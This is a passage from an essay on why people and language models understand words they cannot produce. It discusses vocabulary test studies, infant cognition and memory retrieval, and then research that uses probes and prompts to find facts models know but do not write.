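Guessing can't explain the whole gap. Laufer and Goldstein's study in four modes tested both active and passive recall, and neither gives the learner options to guess from. Active recall scores were 35% of passive recall scores at the 2,000 level, 30% at the 3,000 level and 16% at the 5,000 level. The youngest students took the test of common words, so weaker students getting the harder words doesn't explain the decline.

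### Rare words and spelling

Webb designed the translation study mentioned earlier (*Receptive and Productive Vocabulary Sizes of L2 Learners*, 2008) to remove the differences between the receptive and productive tests. The 83 Japanese students each translated 90 words from English into Japanese and a different 90 from Japanese into English. For about half of the students the sets were swapped, so the study covered all 180 words in both directions without any student seeing the same word twice. The students got no first letters as hints, and Webb scored the spelling of their English answers both strictly and leniently.

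The productive score as a percentage of the receptive score was:

| Rank of the words by frequency | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 701 to 1,900 | 88% | 95% |
| 1,901 to 3,400 | 73% | 91% |
| 3,401 to 6,600 | 65% | 94% |

Under strict scoring, the gap grew as the words became rarer, as in the earlier studies, both for the stronger students (from 93% to 75%) and for the weaker ones (from 84% to 58%). Under lenient scoring, it was small in every band and did not grow. Students who knew the meaning of a rare English word could usually write something close to it but often couldn't spell it. Counting misspelt words removes most of the 35-point shortfall in the rarest band.

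Whether a misspelt answer should count depends on what the learner wants to do. A reader will understand a letter with a few misspelt words, and spelling doesn't matter in conversation, although a learner who is unsure of a word's spelling may also be unsure of its pronunciation. A student filling in an application form may need the exact word. Strict and lenient scores measure different productive abilities, and in Webb's data only the more demanding one falls far behind receptive knowledge for rare words.

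Mochizuki reports that Webb gave three reasons why the gap was so small under lenient scoring. The first is that the test covered only the link between a word and its meaning. A learner who translates a Japanese word correctly as "heavy" may still write "strong rain", and a test that included word combinations would probably have found a larger gap. The other two are that students in Japan receive a lot of explicit vocabulary teaching and that they often memorise translations in both directions.

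The first reason is more convincing than the other two. Waring's learners were also Japanese, and they had the lowest percentages of the four groups in the earlier table. Mochizuki's students, Japanese too, produced about 71% as many words in active recall as in passive recall, even with the first letter as a hint. Japanese teaching alone therefore can't explain why the gap nearly vanished for Webb's students, though it may have helped them. The differences between the tests and their scoring are probably at least as important.

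Laufer and Goldstein's percentages, which never rise above 35%, are hard to reconcile with Webb's, which never fall below 65% for his students as a whole. Both studies compared recall with recall, but their learners differed in age and first language, and they used different words. Studies in several countries have found that productive knowledge lags further behind receptive knowledge on rarer words, at least when the test requires the exact word, but the size of the lag has varied.

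### People who understand but hardly speak

In some people the gap is much wider than average. Bates describes "late talkers", toddlers whose spoken vocabulary is in the lowest tenth for their age. Some are equally behind in understanding, but others understand as much as their peers.

A follow-up of ten late talkers by Donna Thal and her colleagues suggested that those whose understanding was developing on schedule had a much better chance than the others of catching up in the next six to twelve months. This is some evidence that receptive knowledge predicts later speech even when a child is barely speaking. But the sample was very small, and rapid progress in speech is normal for toddlers anyway.

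The gap between understanding a language and speaking it does not always narrow with time, and someone can understand a language for decades without becoming able to speak it fluently. Linguists use the term receptive bilinguals for people who understand a second language, often their family's, but barely speak it. A typical case is a woman who has always answered her grandmother's Cantonese in English.

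The granddaughter's conversations with her grandmother don't show how much Cantonese she understands, because her grandmother talks mostly about food, relatives and whether she is warm enough, and points at things while talking. Bates makes the same objection to parents' reports about infants, who hear words in familiar routines and with gestures to help them. A Cantonese news broadcast might be too hard for the granddaughter, in which case her receptive knowledge is smaller than her family supposes. She might also be able to say more than she does, but prefer English because her cousins laugh at her accent. To measure the gap, a tester would have to check whether she can understand and say the same words without familiar topics or gestures to help her.

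The linguist Eric Lenneberg described the best-known extreme case in 1962. An eight-year-old boy understood English, but a physical defect present from birth had prevented him from learning to speak. Lenneberg used the case to argue against theories in which children learn to understand language by babbling, imitating and practising speech. One clear case is enough to show that speaking isn't necessary for learning to understand.

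The case is less informative about the receptive-productive gap, because people can produce words and sentences without a voice, for example by writing, signing or pointing to letters. The boy couldn't articulate words, but we can't tell from his silence whether he could have chosen the right ones and put them in order. He might have had a very large gap between understanding and speech but a much smaller one between understanding and production in general. His case also doesn't explain why a learner of French who understands "chaussure" fails to come up with it, because the learner has no speech impairment.

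### Why a single figure misleads

The checklist limits how large a receptive-productive gap can be measured in the Italian infants. A child who understands all 408 words and says 204 of them gets a ratio of two to one, even if she understands another 600 words that aren't on the list. As children approach this ceiling, words they newly understand are increasingly likely to be missing from the list, while many of the words they newly say are on it, so the ratio falls faster than it would on a longer list. At eighteen months the infants understood 61% of the listed words, so the ceiling probably explains little of the fall up to that age, but it would matter more with each later month.

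Percentages from lists of different lengths aren't comparable. The Italian form for older toddlers has 670 words, so saying 48% of them means saying about 322 words. On the 408-word form, 48% would be about 196.

Among older learners, Mochizuki's results show how much the choice of words matters. His tests included 25 words from each of the five most common thousands in English. These are his students' average scores in the two recall tests:

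| Frequency band | Passive recall, out of 25 | Active recall, out of 25 | Difference | Active as a share of passive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First thousand | 22.0 | 21.6 | 0.4 | 98% |
| Second thousand | 18.1 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 66% |
| Third thousand | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 58% |
| Fourth thousand | 10.8 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 43% |
| Fifth thousand | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 64% |

A test of only the first thousand words would have shown no gap, because these students were majoring in English and knew those words so well that the two scores had little room to differ. The difference is small in the fifth thousand because the students could recall the meanings of only seven of those words, so it could not have been larger than seven. The share also rises there, from 43% to 64%, against the usual trend for rarer words. With 25 words in each band, the rise may only reflect a few rare words in the test that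 happened to be easy to produce.

The size of the gap depends as much on the format of the tests as on the words. Over all 125 words, active recall was 47% of passive recognition, which is the sort of comparison a researcher makes by pairing a translation test with a multiple-choice test. When both tests used the same format, active recall was 71% of passive recall, and active recognition was 91% of passive recognition. Correcting the recognition scores for blind guessing changes the 47% to 49% and the 91% to 89%.

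## Why understanding usually comes first

The size of the gap among Mochizuki's students depended on which two tests were compared, although their knowledge of English was the same throughout. An explanation of the receptive-productive gap should account for this, as well as for the toddler who fetches her shoe but can't say "shoe". There are at least five candidates:

| Explanation | Why production is harder | Prediction |
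| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech-motor limits | Speakers must control the movements of speech | The gap is largest for words that are hard to pronounce, and disappears when nobody has to speak |
| Communicative intent | Speakers must want to say the word | The gap shrinks when the child has a reason to talk |
| Retrieval | Speakers must find the sound of a word without hearing it | A good hint brings out words that the speaker couldn't produce without it |
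| Graded knowledge | Production needs stronger knowledge than comprehension does | Weakly known words pass receptive tests and fail productive ones |
| Task structure | Speakers choose from their whole vocabulary, listeners from a few likely meanings | Even a machine has a gap, and its size depends on the number of alternatives |

More than one of these can be true of the same child.

### Pronunciation and willingness to speak

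Speech-motor limits explain some of what young children fail to say. *From Recognition to Production* describes a child who can point to a picture of spaghetti but calls it "pasketti". If difficulty with pronunciation delays when children say words, a word's length should have a greater effect on when they say it than on when they understand it. *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages* found this pattern across ten languages. However, its comprehension data came only from younger children, so the pattern may instead arise because length matters more at later ages.

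But children can often imitate sounds that they avoid in their own speech, as Stokes, de Bree and colleagues (2019) point out in *Phonology, Semantics, and the Comprehension–Expression Gap in Emerging Lexicons*. The gap also persists in adults, who learned to pronounce their language long ago, according to *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence* (D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026). Second-language learners also show a gap on written tests, which don't require pronunciation.

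Reluctance to speak probably explains even less of the gap between understanding and speaking. It may be why Bates's infants said so little while researchers were watching, but their parents, who had heard them in many moods, also reported a large gap. Students who leave blanks on a vocabulary test presumably aren't holding back either, since they want the marks.

### Finding the word

The psychologist Janellen Huttenlocher argued in 1974 that a listener hears the sound of a word and has to recall what it stands for, whereas a speaker has the thing in mind and has to recall the sound. Adults notice the difference when a name is on the tip of their tongue and they can't produce it, but understand it immediately when somebody else says it.

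Dapretto and Bjork (2000), in *The Development of Word Retrieval Abilities in the Second Year*, tested this idea with 30 children aged 14 to 24 months. For each child, they chose objects she could already name and hid them in boxes. They asked her "What's in this box?" and later asked her to find each object. Both tasks require the child to remember where the object is, but only the first requires her to produce its name.

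All the children did well at finding the objects. The children with the smallest spoken vocabularies, who said 42 words on average and understood 189, were less likely than the others to name what was in the box. Pictures helped children name the objects, especially those in this group. The children could already say these words, so pronunciation doesn't explain the failures. Reluctance to talk might, but it is less clear why a picture would help with that.

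The most direct evidence that people remember more than they can retrieve comes from older learners. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had 929 high-school students listen to lists of words, each introduced by its category, such as "weapons" before "bomb". Half of the students then recalled the words on a blank answer sheet, and the others used a sheet that listed the categories. For a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students recalled an average of about 16 words without the category names and about 35 with them.

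All the students had heard the list under the same conditions, so the two groups should have had the same number of words in memory when the test began. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words the students didn't recall were available (still in memory) but not accessible (the students couldn't retrieve them under the test conditions).

Some students might have written "bomb" just because it is an obvious weapon. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this on a list where the hints had made a much smaller difference. The students with category names wrote 3.1 more words than the others. Lucky guessing should have made only about 0.16 of those extra words right, but these students got 1.7 more words right than the others.

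What a person can recall also changes from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people tried to recall the same list three times in a row, and recalled only about half of the words all three times. A single failure to recall a word is therefore weak evidence that someone has forgotten it.

We can learn less about availability from recognition tests than we might expect. Tulving and Pearlstone point out that such a test gives people the whole word, so passing it doesn't show that they remember enough to reproduce the word. With the hint "weapons", the student has to supply the word "bomb". By this standard, DeepSeek v3's success when it was shown the answer options did not show that the answer was available to it beforehand.

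Recognition isn't always easier than recall. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, sixteen people learned 48 pairs of words until they could recall them perfectly twice. They then failed to recognise about 10% of the second words when these appeared without their partners. Seeing the first word of a pair had been a better reminder of the second word than seeing the second word alone.

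### Knowledge that comes in degrees

According to the retrieval account, the word is in memory but the speaker can't retrieve it. The speaker may instead have learned the word only weakly, well enough to recognise it but not to say it.

*Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (Munakata, McClelland and colleagues, 1997) develops this idea to explain why infants seem to know about hidden objects months before they retrieve them. At three and a half months, infants look longer at an event that a hidden object should have made impossible, which suggests that they know the object is still there. But they don't retrieve hidden objects until about eight months. A common explanation was that younger infants know where the hidden object is but can't yet move one object to get another.

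Munakata and colleagues taught twelve seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. They then put either a transparent or an opaque screen between the infant and the toy. The infants had to pull the towel in the same way in both cases. On some trials there was no toy, to show how often they pulled the towel anyway. These are the average numbers of successful pulls, out of seven:

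| Screen | With a toy | Without a toy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Opaque | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The toy made much less difference when the infants couldn't see it, even though they had learned the necessary action. The experiment was small, and another ten infants didn't learn to pull the towel reliably enough to take part. Still, the result is hard to explain if the infants knew perfectly well that the toy was there and only lacked the skill to get it. Munakata and colleagues suggest that knowledge of a hidden object strengthens gradually, and that weak knowledge can guide looking but not reaching.

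Stokes had made a similar argument about words, that a child's memory of how a word sounds may be strong enough to recognise the word but too weak to produce it. If so, children should be more likely to say words whose sounds they hear often. Stokes and colleagues tested this with parents' reports on 201 Dutch toddlers. Among the one-syllable words that a child understood, she was more likely to say those that were common in the language or that sounded like many other words. For example, "cat" sounds like "hat", "mat" and "cap", while few words sound like "foot". The number of words related in meaning made no significant difference.

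This fits the graded account, although sounds that occur in many words may also be easier to pronounce. The graded account is hard to separate from the retrieval account, because a hint might work by briefly strengthening a weak memory. But the two accounts suggest different errors. If a word is stored completely but hard to retrieve, a good hint should let the learner produce all of it, whereas an incomplete memory should lead to many near misses. The misspelt answers that Webb's students gave look more like incomplete knowledge.

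### One word out of thousands

The explanations so far concern what happens inside the speaker. In *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose that the gap comes from the structure of the two tasks. Speakers have to select one particular word, while listeners usually choose how to respond to a word in a fairly narrow context. If a father says "shoe" while he and his daughter are looking at the floor, she only has to decide which of the things there he means.

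Hu and colleagues used language models to test this because models have no mouth to control and no reluctance to talk. If those were the only causes of the gap, models wouldn't have one. They found a gap both in text-only models and in models that also handle images. It was smaller in more highly trained models, and larger for predicates (words such as verbs that say something about a thing) than for nouns. Both patterns resemble those in children.

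The result shows that a gap can arise without speech-motor limits or communicative intent. Either may still play a part in children, and the evidence about word length suggests that pronunciation does. The result is less useful for ruling out graded knowledge as a cause, since a partly trained model may also know some words better than others.

A simple calculation shows how the two tasks could produce a gap. Suppose a learner gives each of *N* candidates a score and chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the score. A language model does essentially this with tokens. If the right word's score is higher than every rival's by *s*, the probability of choosing it is

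*p* = *e*^*s* / (*e*^*s* + *N* − 1).

The lead *s* is measured in log-odds, so a lead of 5 makes the right word *e*^5, or about 148, times as likely as any single rival. With four options, the probability of choosing it is 148/(148 + 3), or about 0.98. With 20,000 words to choose from, it is 148/(148 + 19,999), or about 0.007. The learner has the same knowledge in both cases, but almost always passes the first test and almost always fails the second.

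The table shows what happens as the lead grows:

| Lead *s* | Right, from 4 options | Right, from 20,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.7% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The learner can almost always recognise the word before she can produce it regularly. The gap then closes as her knowledge improves, as Hu and colleagues found in more highly trained models. Her knowledge can improve steadily while her production goes from almost never right to usually right over a fairly short stretch.

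### What the calculation leaves out

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption that all rivals are equally strong. In practice, most words, such as "Tuesday", are not plausible names for a dog. Suppose only 20 rivals trail the right word by 5, and the other 19,979 trail it by 15. The learner then produces the right word 88% of the time, and most of the gap disappears. The gap therefore depends on the number of plausible rivals rather than the size of the dictionary. Verbs might have more plausible rivals than nouns, since "run", "race" and "go" can all describe the same scene, which could explain why the gap is larger for predicates.

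The assumption also hides how much a receptive test depends on its wrong options. If the test maker chooses three rivals that each trail the right answer by only 1, the learner answers correctly 48% of the time. She could do worse on this test than on a productive one where most of the rivals are weak.

Toddlers are harder for the theory to explain because they know far fewer than 20,000 words. If a child can say 42 words and the right one has a lead of 5 over each of the others, she would be right 78% of the time. The number of alternatives therefore explains less of the gap between what she understands and what she says than it would for an adult, unless we also count the sounds she could get wrong. Stokes and colleagues also found that toddlers were more likely to say words that sound like many others, although the theory implies that such words should have strong rivals and be harder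 to say.

The calculation also assumes that the learner chooses at random. If she always picked the word with the highest score, she would be right every time on both tests, since the right word is ahead of every rival. Random noise in the scores would make her fail sometimes again. In a language model, the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Halving the temperature doubles every lead, so a lead of 5 becomes 10, and the model's success rate among 20,000 words rises from 0.7% to 52% without any further learning.

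Finally, the calculation uses the same lead for speaking and for listening, but these can differ even in someone who knows the language perfectly. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* treats a language as a joint probability distribution over sentences and meanings. A listener looks for a likely meaning given the sentence, and a speaker looks for a likely sentence given the meaning. If people in a community call a spaniel "dog" 90% of the time and "spaniel" 10% of the time, and never call anything else a spaniel, someone who has learned this exactly will always understand "spaniel" but will say it for only one spaniel in ten. A picture-naming test that accepts only "spaniel" would record a large gap even though she has nothing left to learn.

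Speakers also have to consider who is listening. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes production as the same computation as comprehension, run in the opposite direction. But the speaker in the model has to work out whether the listener will understand the message, and the model penalizes wording that doesn't suit that listener. For example, it penalizes saying "flat" to someone who sounds American, even though "flat" is no harder to pronounce than "apartment" and the speaker may know both words.

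Studies of second-language learners are a better test of whether the number of alternatives matters. Having options to choose from helped Mochizuki's students more than working from word to meaning did, as the task-structure account predicts. But when they had to recall the answer in both directions, they still did better from English into Japanese. In that direction they were retrieving words of their own language rather than foreign ones, so retrieval or the strength of their knowledge probably explains much of the difference.

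Production isn't always harder, either. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, notes that producing some grammatical sentence from a set of formal rules is trivial, while producing one that meets tight constraints can be as hard as analysing a given sentence, or harder. For a learner of French, for example, saying something is much easier than saying what they mean. *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions* reports that Dutch three-year-olds produce some word orders better than they understand them, a result that counting alternatives doesn't predict.

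### Whether the gap belongs to the task or the learner

If the gap came only from the tasks, learners who understand the same number of words should be able to say about the same number. D'Souza and colleagues found otherwise in children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition whose effects include particular difficulty with visual and spatial tasks. They used parents' checklists to compare 67 children with the condition to 1,210 typically developing children. Of the 67, 47 said more words than typical children who understood the same number. Children with Down syndrome or fragile X syndrome did not show this advantage.

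To explore why, D'Souza and colleagues built a neural network that learned 20 invented words by linking a map of sights to a map of sounds. The sights varied more than the sounds, just as dogs vary more in appearance than the word "dog" varies in sound between speakers. The network understood words more easily than it produced them. This gap was about half its usual size in the version that best matched Williams syndrome. That version had several impairments, but the gap shrank because the researchers had disrupted the visual map's ability to group similar objects.

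The simulation is weaker evidence than the checklists. D'Souza and colleagues chose the amounts of variation because those amounts reliably gave comprehension an advantage, so the network shows how a gap could arise, but not that children's gaps arise that way. The children's results alone, however, show that the gap depends on the learner as well as the task.

To the extent that the gap comes from the tasks, we should expect to find it in machines too, and Hu and colleagues did. This makes the comparison between people and language models more than a loose analogy. It also gives us less reason to think that a model which recognises an answer has a hidden ability to produce it. In the calculation, a lead of 5 is all the learner knows about the word, and it gives her 98% on the recognition test and 0.7% on the production test.

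Munakata and colleagues warn against a similar mistake about infants. An infant can behave as if she knew that hidden objects continue to exist without having that principle stored in her mind, just as planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without containing any representation of them. If we say that a model "knows" an answer because it picks the right option, we may be treating a higher score for that option than for the other three as a complete answer that the right prompt would draw out.

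Tulving and Pearlstone's students had something like a hidden store, because they could write down the missing words after a hint that didn't contain them. A high score on a multiple-choice test could come from that kind of knowledge, or from finding the right answer only modestly more plausible than a few weak options. An evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

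## How much language models know but do not produce

A toddler shows that she understands "shoe" by fetching one or looking at its picture. A language model can do neither, so researchers need some other sign of receptive knowledge. They use at least five, and a model can pass one while failing another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each measure would test this fact differently:

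| Measure | What the model receives | What counts as knowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and four venues | The model writes the letter of the right venue |
| Token probabilities | The question, followed by each candidate answer in turn | The right venue is more probable than the wrong ones |
| Judging truth | The question, one proposed answer and a request to say whether it is correct | "Correct" is more probable for the right venue than for the wrong ones |
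| Completion in context | An encyclopedia passage about the band, up to the name of the venue | The model writes the right venue |
| Probing | The question and one proposed answer | A separate classifier scores the right venue above the wrong ones |

The classifier in the last row is a probe. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers train the probe to extract information from these activations, such as whether a proposed answer is correct.

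Multiple choice, truth judgements and probing all present the right answer to the model, so they are receptive in the same sense as receptive tests for people. Completion is productive because the model has to write the name itself, but the passage is a strong hint, like the category names that helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students. Token probabilities are harder to classify because the researcher supplies the candidates, but the same probabilities determine what the model writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) treats token probabilities as a measure of production.

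Token probabilities also depend on what the researcher has asked the model to do. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about animals, then recomputed the probability of every token in the same poems after a different opening request. The probabilities changed by 0.010 on average when the new request also asked for a poem, and by 0.034 when it asked for a rating of the poem. With a wider set of requests, the ratio between the two changes fell from more than three to about 1.8. The effect appeared in all five models they tried. A researcher who switches from asking a model to write to asking it to judge therefore also changes the probabilities, though the experiment doesn't measure knowledge.

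### When the question gets in the way

A researcher can test in two ways whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. She can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. Or she can put the same fragment inside a question about which word is likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the two words as answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these methods on six models, including two from the GPT-3.5 family.

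Hu and Levy's tests included predicting the last word of a sentence, deciding whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview, and choosing the grammatical sentence from "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Reading a model's probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking it questions, or better. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such a question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Other researchers had already made claims about GPT-3's understanding of language based on such failures.

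Hu and Frank tested whether demanding tasks lower the scores of weak models more than strong ones, just as difficult tests can hide more of what younger children know. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and one model at ten points during its training. Each of the four tasks had a more demanding version, such as writing the answer, and a less demanding one, such as comparing the probabilities of given answers. The difference in scores between the two versions shrank as models got larger, significantly so in three of the four tasks. It also changed during training. On number puzzles, accuracy rose earlier in the less demanding version than when the model had to write the answer.

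The exception was a set of trick questions. One says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the easier version of the test, a model got credit if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Larger models strongly favored the tempting answer. Small models slightly favored the right one, but they gave much more probability to answers that were neither. The small models had not learned to favor the tempting answer, so their result doesn't show that they understood the puzzle but couldn't write the answer. A low-demand test can therefore credit a model with an ability it lacks, as well as reveal one it has.

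Models much larger than these still have a considerable gap between what they know and what they produce on factual questions. These models are small by current standards, and the trend suggests that large models should perform only slightly worse when a question is awkward.

### Facts that a model ranks first but never writes

Gekhman and colleagues wanted to know whether models contain more facts than they express. They needed a definition of knowledge that would work both for what a model writes and for its activations, so they based it on ranking. Take a question, a set of correct answers (usually different wordings of one answer) and a set of plausible wrong ones. Score every answer by some method, pair each correct answer with each wrong one, and compute

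*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

By a given scoring method, a model knows the answer perfectly if *K* is 1. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the experiment used only one phrasing.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows three scores for each of six candidate answers from the model Gemma 2 9B. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, the second is the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked, and the third is a probe's estimate of whether the answer is correct.

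| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model gives "Volvo" a higher probability than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" a higher probability than none. Its output probabilities therefore rank the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, while the probe does so in all eight.

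The study used about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represented a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the reference answer if the model had not written it. A different language model graded the answers. Accepting only exact matches with the reference answer would have missed over 60% of the correct ones.

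The probe had a higher average *K* than any of the three scores based on the models' outputs, for every model and every type of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so if the best output score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. It would not mean that 40% of the model's facts were hidden.

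For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9%, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it. The figure drops to 7.2% when counting only the cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has only about a 5% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that.

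The number of alternatives helps to explain the gap in children, but it can't explain these cases. In the earlier calculation, the right word was more probable than any single alternative, and a wrong word was more likely overall only because there were so many alternatives. In the Volvo example, the model is far more likely to write one particular wrong answer than the right one, even though the probe ranks that wrong answer near the bottom.

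"Perfect" knowledge in this sense can still be weak, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers. The probe ranks "Volvo" above "BMW Group" with scores of 0.080 and 0.065. If it had been used to classify each answer separately as right or wrong, with a cut-off of 50%, it would have classified all six as wrong.

The probe also missed many right answers that the models did write. Taking each model's most likely next token at every step gave the right answer to 21.2% of the questions, on average. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, or 32.0% with the reference answer added. But the samples included at least one right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe picked a right answer for only about half of those questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those right answers were lucky guesses, which is plausible with 1,000 attempts.

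### What training the probe adds

The comparison may be unfair, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions with known answers, while the scores based on the model's outputs involved no training. The probe might therefore do better because of this training rather than because of knowledge already in the model.

The probe, a small classifier, probably didn't learn the facts from its training questions. The researchers removed any training question that also appeared in the test, and a probe trained on 1,000 questions did almost as well as one trained on 2,000. If a probe had no training questions about the Volvo B58, its information about that bus must come from the model.

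The probe sometimes ranked answers first that the model never wrote. It would have ranked those answers low if it had learned to detect what the model was likely to write. Likelihood would have been a useful clue in training, because the correct answers were the model's first choices and the wrong ones came from much more random sampling.

The objection is stronger for the size of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge only if its activations rank answers better than any possible score based on its outputs, but they tested only three such scores. The best one came from asking the model, with a single prompt, whether an answer was correct. A better prompt, or some training in judging answers, might have narrowed the 40% gap considerably.

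*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training can matter. The researchers trained probes to classify requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need any processing such as arithmetic, and whether they change something in the world, as booking a hotel does but finding one doesn't. They then gave the models four examples and asked them to classify the same requests in words. In four models, the probes got all three labels right for 92% to 95% of requests, while the models' own answers did so for 54% to 69%.

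They also trained classifiers that used only the text of the requests and had no access to the models' activations. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Ordinary requests | Requests with misleading wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own answers | 68% | not reported |
| Classifier using words and word pairs | 83% | 39% |
| Classifier using words and letter sequences | 86% | 36% |
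| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 84% | 37% |
| Probe | 94% | 60% |

On ordinary requests, the probe beat the model's own answers by 26 points, but a classifier of words and letter sequences also beat them by 18. Those 18 points probably come from the 1,600 labelled examples of an unfamiliar classification scheme, and it would make no sense to attribute them to knowledge hidden in Llama. The activations do add something, since the probe beat the best text classifier by 8 points on ordinary requests and by 22 on misleading ones. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might get the models to express the same labels.

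*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses a similar control for logical inference. A probe identified valid conclusions with 89.8% accuracy on trials where the model's own choices were right 50% of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the full probe scored 0.96, and a control probe that had only the candidate conclusions, without the premises, scored 0.82. Much of what the full probe picked up was therefore how plausible a conclusion sounded. When the right and wrong conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", the control fell to 0.59 while the full probe still scored 0.92. These scores are much better evidence that the activations contained the result of an inference.

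*LUMOS* (2026) measures the knowledge that a model retains by averaging a probe's scores over correct answers only. A probe that gave high scores to every answer would do well on this measure, just as a learner who ticks every word does well on a yes/no vocabulary test without invented words. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking correct answers against wrong ones.

### Facts that a model recalls only in context

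Probing a model requires access to its activations, which companies usually don't give to outsiders. Calderon and colleagues therefore tested 13 models, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, using only the models' written answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and prepared ten questions about each.

Two questions tested whether the model had stored the fact, which Calderon and colleagues call encoding. One gave the original passage up to the missing name and asked the model to continue. The other gave the same passage followed by a direct question. Four more tested knowledge without the passage. Two asked about the fact in the order of the article ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). The last four were multiple-choice versions. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than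 half of its gradable answers were right.

They gave the knowledge questions both with and without thinking, which is text that the model writes for itself before answering. This produces five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
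| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking. With thinking, they still failed on 11% to 12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models' main problem is accessing facts rather than storing them.

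Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question about a fact, independently of the others and with or without the passage. Then 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) would count as encoded, and about 66% (0.9⁴) as known. That looks like the gap in the strongest models, even though the passage made no difference.

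Real results are less independent than this, because a model that passes one question about a fact will usually pass others. We can also remove part of the problem by looking only at the questions in the article's order. GPT-5 passed these for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it still failed on about 17%. The original passage probably helps, but less than one would conclude from the headline figures.

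The same problem affects Calderon and colleagues' interpretation that Gemini-3-Pro has stored rare facts but struggles to retrieve them. The model encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited, a difference of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3%, a difference of 21 points. But in the simple calculation, lowering the chance of passing each question from 95% to 80% reduces encoding by only about 4 points and knowledge by about 40. The pattern could therefore arise because rare facts are harder on every question. A better test would apply the same rule to both kinds of question, for example by requiring the model to pass two out of two.

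This comparison resembles Tulving and Pearlstone's comparison of recall with and without hints. It doesn't compare receptive with productive knowledge, since the model has to write the name in both cases. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a suitable context might also bring out the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found in models' activations. This would be worth testing directly by giving the models the original passages for facts that only the probe could identify.

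### The reversal curse

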